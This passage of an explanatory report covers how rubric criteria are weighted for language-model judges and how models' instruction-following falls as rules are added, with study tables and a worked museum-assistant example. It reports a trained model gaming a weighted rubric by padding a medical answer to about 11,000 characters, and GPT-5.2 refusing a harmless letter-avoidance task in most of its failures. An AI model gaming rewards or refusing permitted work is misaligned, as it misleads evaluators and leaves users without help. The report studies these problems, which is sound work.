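Importance levels avoid that false precision. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label each criterion, then converts the labels to weights that the researchers chose and that stay the same for every test item: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. But the weights are still arbitrary, and two important criteria together outweigh an essential one.

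Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric with its labels and asked for a single rating. Models trained on these ratings did best overall. The researchers describe fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret, which is a considerable advantage for an evaluator.

The right weights can depend on the task. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers three sets of weights for one rubric. Reasoning about the order of events has a weight of 25% for interpreting a long patient record and 0% for making a diagnosis.

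A language model can also supply the weights, but how it is asked matters. *TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo weight InFoBench's criteria in three ways and measured how well the results correlated with four students' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Source of the weights | Average correlation with the students |
|---|---|
| Model ranks the criteria | 0.13 |
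| Model scores each criterion from 1 to 5 | 0.28 |
| Model arranges the criteria in a tree | 0.72 |
| Another student | 0.74 |

In the tree, "Is the text a letter?" sits above "Is the letter warm and supportive?" because the second question matters only if the answer to the first is yes. A criterion's weight is 1 divided by its level, so criteria at the second level get half the weight of those at the top. The new weights moved GPT-3.5 Turbo from fifth of seven models to third and lowered Claude 2.1's score by 3.6 points. In the cases where weighted and unweighted scores differed most, people agreed with the weighted score 68% of the time.

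A tree would help Ada less because her rules on bullets, spelling and prices don't depend on one another, so most of them would sit at the same level and get the same weight. The tree reflects how an instruction is structured, which happens to match what people care about in a letter. But the museum puts facts ahead of style because of the consequences of a mistake, and that priority doesn't show in the structure of the rules.

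### Weights from pairwise comparisons

People who can't say how much a criterion is worth can often say which of two criteria matters more. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) build weights from such comparisons using Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), a four-step method that relies on a language model.

1. The model sees the user's prompt, the whole rubric and two highlighted criteria. It picks the more important one or answers "neutral". It then compares the same pair in the opposite order, because models tend to favour one position. A preference counts only if both answers agree.
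2. The results go into a table called a comparison matrix. If criterion i beats criterion j, the entry in row i and column j is a fixed ratio α, and the mirror entry is 1/α. If neither wins, both entries are 1.
3. A calculation turns the matrix into weights that add up to 1.
4. A consistency check looks for comparisons that don't fit together. If there are too many, the model reconsiders every pair after seeing its earlier answers and reasons. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

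Take three of Ada's criteria and set α to 3. Facts beat both style rules, and the style rules tie.

| | Facts | No bullets | No exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| No bullets | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| No exclamation marks | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, a set of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix. Here it is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

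Facts: 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8 = 3 × 0.6

Each style rule: 1/3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6 = 3 × 0.2

Every number has grown by the same factor, the eigenvalue λ, which is 3. When the comparisons fit together perfectly, λ equals the number of criteria, K, and each weight is exactly as many times another as the matrix says. Otherwise λ is larger, and the consistency index measures the excess:

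CI = (λ − K) / (K − 1)

In the example, CI is 0. Suppose instead that the model's comparisons had ranked facts above bullets, bullets above exclamation marks and exclamation marks above facts. All three weights would be one third, just as they would be if the criteria were equally important, but λ would be 4.33 and CI 0.67. The method divides CI by its average for random matrices of the same size and requires a review if the result exceeds a threshold.

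A clear order can also produce some inconsistency. If facts matter more than length, length more than style, and facts more than style, the first two comparisons imply that facts should weigh nine times as much as style, but the matrix allows only a ratio of three. The resulting weights are about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, with a consistency index (CI) of 0.07. This kind of inconsistency is harmless, because Yang and colleagues prove that the weights keep the right order when the comparisons contain no contradiction.

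### How much the weights help

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six collections of paired replies for which the better reply was known. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts and differed only in the weights. The table shows how often the better reply got the higher score, counting each tie as half.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers directly from a model | Best rival method | ICW |
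|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.762 |

The largest gain, 4.2 percentage points, is on Precise-IF, which tests whether replies follow precise instructions. The lead over the best competing method is at most 1.3 points. The competing methods include using the importance levels of Gunjal and colleagues, averaging numbers from a model over several rounds, and reducing the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to coincide.

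The comparison may slightly favour ICW, because the researchers chose the ratio α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. However, on the four benchmarks where they varied α, ICW beat the strongest rival on average at every value they tried from 2 upwards. Asking about one pair at a time also seems to improve accuracy. When the model compared all the pairs in a single query, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 0.758, which was lower than with equal weights.

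Changing the judge has a much larger effect than changing the weights. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 0.589 to 0.802 across five judges. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, ICW improved results by less than a point on Precise-IF and lowered them by a fraction of a point on ResearchQA. An evaluator with limited time should therefore improve the judge's verdicts before refining the weights.

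Weights can affect which of two replies scores higher only when each meets a criterion the other misses. If one reply meets every criterion the other meets and one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. When each reply does miss something the other meets, equal weights often produce ties, and even rough weights can break them correctly more than half the time. That could explain why the exact value of α makes so little difference.

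ICW needs K(K − 1) queries per round, which is 56 for Ada's eight criteria and 342 for a rubric of 19, the median in ComplexConstraints. The museum would need to run most of these queries only once, since its rubric hardly changes. But it already knows its priorities, which a model can only estimate from the prompt.

### Double counting and uneven verdicts

The effective weight of a requirement can differ from the weight the evaluator assigns, for example when criteria overlap. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one reply explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours, and another only recommends them. The second scores higher because three criteria, worded slightly differently, all reward the recommendation. Ada's criterion for "reserved" ignores punctuation to avoid such overlap.

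The rival method that gives less weight to criteria that tend to be met together addresses this, and on ResearchQA it came within 0.2 points of ICW. But such criteria can still require different things. If models usually get the adult and child prices right together, the method would treat the two as partly redundant, although a visitor needs both. In ICW, the model is instructed to rank a duplicate below a unique requirement, but each duplicate still gets some weight. Merging or deleting duplicates before weighting is more reliable than either method.

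Another reason is that judges separate good replies from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. They define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for replies that truly meet it minus its average score for those that don't. The effective weight is

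effective weight = assigned weight × gain

When the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is 1 minus the sum of its wrong-fail and wrong-pass rates. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of the reserved replies and wrongly passes 40% of the chatty ones, the gain is 0.5, so the persona criterion has half the influence the museum intended.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing by the gain, using the true labels, but the share of groups of replies that their judge ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on the criteria it grades worst. Limiting how much any one criterion can separate two replies worked better.

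### Whether weights can express a strict order

Ada's priority line (facts, then length, then style and persona), read strictly, means that good style can never make up for a wrong price. Weights can express this for a single reply if each requirement's weight exceeds the combined weight of all lower-priority requirements. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, facts meet this condition because the other seven requirements add up to 9, so any reply with correct facts scores higher than any reply without them.

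They don't do so for length, which has the same weight as a ban on bullets. If the museum counts the source rule as style, it could give a weight of 1 to each of the six style and persona rules, 7 to length and 14 to facts. With 33 criteria in strict order, though, each weight must be roughly double the last. The heaviest would be over four billion times the lightest, and the lower criteria would have almost no effect on the score.

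Weights from pairwise comparisons usually fall short of this. If facts rank above each of Ada's other seven criteria, and those seven tie with one another, treating each win as a 3-to-1 ratio gives facts a weight of 0.3 and the others 0.1 each. The wrong-price reply and the untidy reply then both score 0.7. The criteria are ranked correctly, but three minor faults still lower the score as much as a false price.

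*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a model learns to exploit such trade-offs. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each case, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers held out from training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

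| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating based on the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under the weighted sum, the model learned to collect easy points. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers had found this incentive before training by editing the model's answers. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

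Grouping the criteria while keeping their wording the same recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A reply earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group, so meeting easy criteria can't make up for failing a hard one in the same group. It can still make up for a failure in another group, which may be why appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's. In a related version with rewritten groups, partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be what helped.

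This is good evidence that a weighted sum can be a poor target for training, and that the one alternative set of weights didn't fix the problem. Other weights might, and a language model rather than a physician graded the answers. The risk is also smaller when the model being scored never trained on the rubric, because training hasn't pushed it towards the points that are easiest to earn.

Averaging scores across replies can also rank models wrongly, even when the weights for each reply are right. Suppose getting the facts right has a weight of 10, getting the sources right has a weight of 3, and six other rules have a weight of 1 each. A model that always gets the facts and sources right but always breaks the other six rules scores 13/19, or 0.684. A second model writes a perfect reply 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time its only mistake is a wrong price. Its average is 0.6 +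 0.4 × 9/19 = 0.789, so it ranks above the model that never gets a price wrong.

A gate on facts lowers the second model to 0.6 and puts the first ahead. But if the second model got the price wrong only 30% of the time, it would score 0.7 and lead again. To apply its order of priorities strictly, the museum would have to compare the models on the share of replies with correct facts, and look at length and then style only when those shares are nearly equal. It should decide in advance how small a gap to ignore, because otherwise a chance difference of one reply could determine which model it picks.

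## Why success falls as requirements are added

Suppose Ada meets each of her eight requirements in 95% of her replies, and breaking one doesn't change her chance of breaking another. The share of replies that meet all eight is then 0.95⁸, or about 66%. About one reply in three breaks at least one requirement, even though she breaks each one only 5% of the time. For 90% of her replies to meet all eight, she would have to meet each requirement about 98.7% of the time.

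This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a requirement is as easy to meet in a long list as on its own. Neither assumption is quite true, and the two errors bias the result in opposite directions.

### From one requirement to twelve

Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation measures the decline in the most detail. Each prompt requests a short text on a topic such as renewable energy and adds 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, ranging from avoiding a word to solving a logic puzzle. Programs made 314,108 checks on replies from 15 models, excluding prompts with contradictory rules.

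With one requirement, the models passed 70.7% of tasks on average. With eight, they still met 40.7% of the individual requirements but passed only 5.7% of tasks. With twelve, the figures were 29.2% and 1.4%. Vasileva describes the decline for k requirements with the formula

requirement pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so each added requirement brings the rate down to about 92% of its previous level. She fitted the curve to prompts with one to eight requirements, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points. The task pass rate falls much faster, losing about 31% of its value with each addition.

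The curve fits the average better than it fits individual models. Claude Opus 4.7 keeps 97.7% of its requirement pass rate with each added requirement, while DeepSeek V4 Pro keeps only 72.1%. At twelve requirements, ten of the 15 models did better than their curves predicted. The table shows the number of requirements at which each model's task pass rate fell below half.

| Requirements | Models that first fell below 50% |
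|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Grok 4.1 |
| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

These thresholds depend on the rules. Many of Vasileva's are deliberately awkward, and easier rules would raise every model's threshold. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently, its chance of meeting all of them falls below half at seven requirements. At 99%, that happens at 69 requirements. Vasileva notes that the best models' limit of five or six is close to estimates of human working memory, though she doesn't claim a shared mechanism. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since multiplying the probabilities can produce such a limit on its own.

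### Do requirements fail independently?

Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of rules to find out whether some rules interfere with others. A correlation of 0 means that failing one rule is unrelated to failing the other, and 1 means that the two always fail together. The average was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a poem with the wrong number of lines would break both a line-count rule and an acrostic rule. Only one pair had a notable negative correlation. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, and that choosing compatible rules won't prevent success from collapsing as rules are added.

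The task pass rates don't fit that conclusion very well. If models meet 40.7% of requirements and failures are independent, the share of replies that meet all eight should be 0.407⁸, or under 0.1%, but it was 5.7%.

Part of the gap comes from averaging models with very different success rates. With eight requirements, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and Kimi K2.6 met 14.7%. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, nearly all of it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

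If each prompt draws its rules at random, prompts with easy rules balance those with hard ones, and the expected task pass rate is the same as if every rule were equally difficult. Differences in difficulty would raise the rate only if easy rules tended to appear in the same prompts. The filter that removes incompatible rules could cause some of this clustering.

The gap also appears within single models, where averaging across models can't be the cause. On tasks with five requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of the requirements. If its failures were independent, it would have passed 33% of those tasks, but it passed at least half. On tasks with six requirements, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them, which would give a pass rate of 40%, and it also passed at least half. These models' failures must therefore cluster in certain replies.

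One likely reason is that some replies fail almost completely. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on solvable prompts were refusals, which miss most requirements at once. Replies that run out of space before the answer or omit the answer tags do the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often omitted the tags, met 42.1% of all requirements and passed 39.4% of all tasks, so its replies mostly passed everything or failed nearly everything. Vasileva's figure for each pair of rules is the median across models, which gives little weight to models that behave this way.

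Weak correlations also add up, because eight requirements form 28 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for linked outcomes, would predict a task pass rate of roughly 2.7%, compared with 1.5% if the requirements were independent. Two requirements can therefore be nearly independent even though assuming independence across all eight gives a poor estimate. Compounding still causes the steep drop in success, but the drop is smaller because failures tend to occur on the same tasks.

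### The same decline in conversations

Xu and colleagues found a similar drop in ComplexIF with far fewer requirements. In the part that programs check, the average task pass rate of 14 models was 33.4% with one requirement, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 59.3% with one requirement to 31.6% with three.

Most models' pass rates fell by a similar proportion as requirements were added, regardless of how well the models did with one. The Claude and open-weight models passed between 16.4% and 40.7% of tasks with one requirement, and each model's pass rate fell to about a third of its initial value with three. Only the two Gemini models did clearly better, with pass rates falling to about half.

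In the judge-graded part, the average task pass rate fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20. In the latter group, failures were concentrated in the same tasks. Models met about 84% of the individual criteria, and if failures had been independent, only about 9% of the tasks would have passed, even when calculated separately for each model. There were only 24 such tasks, so the exact size of the gap between 9% and 28.3% is uncertain.

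Xu and colleagues checked independence in the program-checked part as well. Every model passed more tasks than independence predicts, by an average of 3 percentage points with two requirements and 6 points with three. They attribute this to the tasks themselves, since some make every requirement hard to meet. (The length of the conversation had no detectable effect between four and ten turns.)

### Does each requirement also get harder?

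In Vasileva's test, the requirement pass rate fell by more than half as the number of requirements rose from one to twelve. In ComplexIF it stayed roughly flat, at 33.4%, 40.1% and 37.6% with one, two and three requirements. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in meeting all the requirements at once, and that adding one doesn't make the others harder to meet.

The range of requirement counts may be too narrow to show the effect. Over the same range, the average in Vasileva's test fell only from 70.7% to 61.4%. The filter that removed unsolved tasks from ComplexIF may also hide some of the effect, because it probably discarded many cases where an extra requirement made the others much harder. Finally, rules that dictate the whole reply appear only in tasks with one requirement, so tasks with more requirements contain a different mix of rules.

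Vasileva's test could exaggerate the decline. Most models were limited to 4,096 output tokens, and a model that reasons at length about many rules can reach that limit before it answers. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 87.7% of its requirement pass rate with each addition, up from 73.0%.

Harada and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison, adding up to ten rules to the same writing tasks. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

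| Model | Requirement pass rate, one rule | Requirement pass rate, ten rules | Task pass rate, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 0% |

Each rule became harder to follow as more were added, much more so for some models than for others. GPT-4o's per-rule pass rate fell from 94% to 85%. If it had stayed at 94%, compounding alone would have lowered the task pass rate to about 54% with ten rules. The drop to 85% accounts for the rest of the decline, because 0.85¹⁰ is about 20%, almost exactly the rate that Harada and colleagues observed.

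They repeated this check for six models, using a separate success rate for each rule. When they multiplied rates from prompts with a single rule, their predictions of how often a model would follow all ten rules were off by an average of 34 percentage points. When they used rates from prompts that contained all ten, the average error was 2 points. An evaluator who tests each of Ada's rules alone and multiplies the results will therefore probably overestimate how often she follows them all. The 2-point error also suggests that failures bunched together less in this test than in Vasileva's.

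In a coding-style test by the same researchers, compliance with one rule fell sharply when others were added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines to 79 characters in 97% of replies when that was the only rule, but in 2% when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. One of the other rules requires a copy of the MIT License, a standard legal notice, and a model that writes the notice in long lines breaks the limit. If that is the cause, telling the model to wrap the notice would fix most of the problem. Vasileva is probably right that no choice of rules prevents the general decline, but it is still worth checking whether a single pair of rules causes many of the failures.

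### Predicting success from the number of rules

A museum can't test every combination of rules it might use. Harada and colleagues tried to predict the task pass rate p from the number of rules k alone, with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bk

Here a and b are numbers fitted separately for each model, and b is negative when success falls as rules are added. The regression's predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points on combinations of ten rules that were not used to fit it. About 500 test prompts were enough for stable estimates.

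Extrapolation worked less well. A regression fitted on prompts with up to nine rules was off by 3 points on average when predicting the result for ten, while one fitted on up to five rules was off by 15. The formula also doesn't account for which rules are hard, so it works only as long as future prompts draw on the same mixture of rules. If the museum replaced its spelling rule with an exact word count, it would have to measure again.

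Models with similar scores on short tests can perform very differently when they have more rules to follow. Harada and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B all score between 84.1 and 86.1 on IFEval, but with ten rules they passed 19%, 21% and 2% of tasks, respectively.

### Lists of up to 500 rules

In IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov describes, models write a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words, each of which counts as one instruction. When given 500 words, the best of the 20 models included only 68% of them. Some reasoning models, such as o3, were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. Most errors were omissions.

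Newer models still struggle with long lists. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models in July 2026 by having them write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the task pass rate.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
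|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

If failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's results would mean it followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Eliav added simple rules about single words, so the average rule should have become easier to follow. The drop is further evidence that rules get harder to follow in long lists, although fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is also a harder writing task.

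Eliav also tested whether presentation helps by writing the same rules as a bulleted Markdown list, plain text, flowing prose or a table, and placing them in either the system prompt or the user's message. No format prevented the collapse in any model. For four of the five models, the difference between Markdown and plain text was small and mostly inconsistent. Qwen 35B did better with plain text, with a requirement pass rate 4.8 percentage points higher at 160 rules.

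Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception on prose and tables. With 40 rules, its requirement pass rate was 18.1 points lower for prose than for plain text. Many of the affected replies contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's check of the rules, instead of an essay.

The placement of the rules mattered about as much as their format, but its effect differed between models. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's requirement pass rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. It made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. The museum can easily try both placements, but a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

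The order of the rules seems to matter mainly in long lists. In Vasileva's test, which used at most twelve rules in random order, a rule's position was almost unrelated to whether models followed it. In IFScale, models given 150 to 200 instructions broke the later ones noticeably more often than the early ones. In even longer lists, the errors were spread evenly.

### Measuring a model's capacity

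None of these results separates the effect of the number of rules from the effect of their difficulty. Kutomanov tried to do so in October 2026 with rules so simple that they are interchangeable. Each rule requires the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. A program can determine the right answer for every word, so each word to be replaced is a separate test of one rule.

A model's instruction capacity is the largest number of rules at which it still makes a given share of replacements correctly. In 642,430 replacement tests, GPT-4o mini had a capacity of about 37 or 38 rules at a 95% success rate. Its capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules at full replacement density, where the text calls for the most replacements. The difficulty that even a simple rule adds therefore depends on how often the model has to apply it.

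The 95% applies to each replacement, not to the whole reply. If errors were independent, a text with 100 replacements would be perfect only 0.6% of the time. A capacity of 37 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o mini could follow a style guide with 37 rules. Kutomanov intends the measure to calibrate a future tool that would express any prompt's load in the same units. This would first require showing that an instruction like "sound reserved" adds as much load as a predictable number of word replacements. So far, the published capacity covers only one old model.

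### What helps

In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found large gains from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 9B's task pass rate from 16.0% to 28.0% and Qwen3.5 27B's from 22.3% to 37.6%. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% with low reasoning effort to 23.1% with high effort. With reasoning on, the Qwen models used between 5,300 and 6,100 tokens per reply, up from about 700.

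Reasoning also helped in the test by Harada and colleagues. With ten rules, o3-mini passed 53% of tasks at low reasoning effort, 64% at medium and 78% at high. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through the rules one by one before writing its answer, and passed twice as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.

Vasileva tested three other remedies, each on three models.

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Write a plan before answering | No consistent change |
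| Check and revise the first reply | Task pass rate up by 0 points (Claude Opus 4.7), 3.7 (GPT-5.5) and 11.5 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Make five attempts and count any success | Task pass rate up by at most 22 to 24 points |

The findings that reasoning helps and planning doesn't come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though reasoning presumably helps by letting a model plan. Xu and colleagues compared long reasoning with almost none, so the models gained both a way of working and several thousand extra tokens to work in. Vasileva gave the models the same output budget with and without the instruction to plan, so her result shows only that the instruction adds nothing once they have the extra space. The larger budget helped even without that instruction, as DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five requirements instead of three.

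The two studies also used different models. Xu and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen models, so switching it on had plenty of room to improve results. Vasileva's three models included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which already reason at length and may have been planning before they were told to. Planning in advance also doesn't fix a miscount in the finished text, whereas a model that reasons can draft a sentence, count the words and try again. To find out which part of reasoning helps, researchers could give a Qwen model the same number of extra tokens to plan, to draft or to check, and compare the results.

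Repeated attempts helped less than independent attempts would have. If Ada's replies were perfect 66% of the time and each attempt were independent, five attempts would include at least one perfect reply more than 99% of the time. In Vasileva's test, independent attempts would have raised the task pass rate by 51 to 54 points at best, more than twice the actual gain. The five replies almost always differed in wording, but the models tended to fail the same prompts each time. Someone also has to pick out the successful reply, and a judge may choose the wrong one.

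For prompts with dozens of rules, Eliav recommends splitting the list across several turns or adding a separate validation step, but didn't test either. Kutomanov describes an experiment on long conversations in which repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised the share of requirements that models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Repetition should help most when the model fails to retrieve a rule from the input, and less when it retrieves the rule but can't follow it.

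None of these remedies stops the compounding, so the most valuable improvement is to get the model to meet each requirement more reliably. If Ada met each of hers 98% of the time instead of 95%, 85% of her replies would be perfect instead of 66%. The museum could also use ordinary code on its website, instead of the model, to remove exclamation marks and bullets and convert times to the 24-hour clock before the visitor sees the reply. That would leave Ada five requirements, and at 95% each, with independent failures, about 77% of her replies would be perfect.

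## Which requirements models miss most, and why

How reliable Ada can be depends on which rules the museum gives her, because models meet some kinds of rule almost every time and others hardly ever. The table shows ten of the 36 rules in Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, ordered by how often 15 models met them. The last column covers prompts with 1 to 12 rules, and prompts with more rules count for more because they contribute more checks.

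| Rule | Met when it is the only rule | Met across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Write a set number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 87% | 38% |
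| Start each sentence with the previous one's last word | 86% | 30% |
| Never repeat a word | 47% | 28% |

Exact word counts and exact character counts rank below all of these, at 15% or less.

A model can decide once to use no digits and then stick to it, but most of the rules with the lowest success rates depend on what it has already written, so it has to keep track of the whole answer. Success on these rules also falls fastest as the list of rules grows. Each added rule lowers the success rate by about 7.3% of its original value for rules on structure, and by about 3.6% for rules on particular words or letters.

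Most of Ada's style rules, such as the bans on exclamation marks and bullets, are the easy kind. The model has to track her word limit, but a maximum is much easier to meet than an exact count, and her composed reply uses only 28 of the 80 words.

### Near misses

Vasileva's programs give partial credit as well as a pass or fail. If a rule requires 50 words, a reply of 48 fails but earns about 0.96. She uses the difference to explain which rules decline fastest:

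gap = average partial credit − share of replies that pass

The gap between partial credit and the pass rate is 50 points for never repeating a word (78.6% against 28.4%) and 0.2 points for producing a set structure in JSON. Compliance tended to decline faster for rules with larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.58 in absolute value. Vasileva takes a large gap to mean that a model understood the rule but couldn't follow it throughout the answer.

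In one such reply, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted the sentences, counted the words and corrected itself, but ended with counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Two of the three pairs that should have matched were off by one word.

High partial credit doesn't always show understanding, though. The letter "m" makes up 2% to 3% of English text, so if partial credit for avoiding it is the share of permitted letters, a reply that ignored the ban would still earn about 97%. The gap also predicts decline barely better than a rule's difficulty alone (0.57).

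A simpler explanation is that some rules apply to more sentences, which gives a model more chances to break them. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of sentences, it will follow a rule that covers all of a ten-sentence reply about 90% of the time, and a rule about one sentence 99% of the time. If a longer list of rules raises the error rate to 5%, those figures fall to about 60% and 95%. Partial credit, scored as the share of sentences that comply, would still average 95% for both rules.

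Neither explanation accounts for the ban on a letter, which has a gap of 49 points but barely declines as the list grows. Vasileva found that in 71% of the failures, the banned letter first appeared in the opening fifth of the reply, and she concludes that models use the letter almost immediately or not at all. But a model that ignored the rule would produce the same result, because a letter that makes up 4% of English text first appears after about 25 letters on average, a tenth of the way through a 50-word reply.

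When a model is told to avoid a letter, some of its failures have little to do with writing ability. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, and in 443 of those cases it refused the task and used the letter in its explanation. An evaluator should read a sample of failures before concluding that a rule is hard for a model.

### Formatting and conditions

Models also did worst on formatting in *CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test built from realistic tasks. It tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 64 instructions that combine several kinds of requirement. One model ran both with and without reasoning.

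| Kind of requirement | Lowest and highest compliance |
|---|---|
| Content | 80% to 99% |
| Suitability to the situation | 75% to 92% |
| Logic and reasoning | 63% to 94% |
| Formatting and structure | 57% to 67% |

Every model did worst on formatting requirements. Xue and colleagues suggest that this is because format rules, such as word limits, often depend on the content. The grading may also contribute, because they used both programs and a judge model, and a program detects a broken word limit more reliably than a judge model detects a weak argument. The real difference between formatting and the other kinds of requirement could therefore be smaller than the scores show.

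Conditional requirements add another way to fail, because the model must first work out whether the rule applies. In another 70 tasks in CCR-Bench, models carry out procedures, such as booking a flight, that branch depending on conditions. In some, the model must also recognise that it needs to start a smaller procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting 84% of its steps right and completing 70% of tasks. Qwen3 32B completed 39% with reasoning and 16% without.

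All the models did worse when one procedure contained another and as the number of steps grew. The paper gives no separate score for conditional branches, so these results don't show whether models misjudge conditions or just make more mistakes in long procedures. ComplexBench provides better evidence that conditions cause mistakes, because it includes groups of instructions that differ only in the condition.

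### Bans that bring the word to mind

Bans seem easy for models to follow in some tests and hard in others. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models up to five rules at once, and the models obeyed bans on commas and on particular words at least 99% of the time. But in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) found conditions under which a small Qwen model broke a ban in 44% of its answers.

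Rana used 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious one-word answer, such as "A hammer is used to drive in ___". The first step was to measure the probability P that the model would give the expected word when nothing forbade it. Rana then added an instruction not to use that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt. This curve fits the results:

chance of breaking the ban = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P))

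The curve gives about 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

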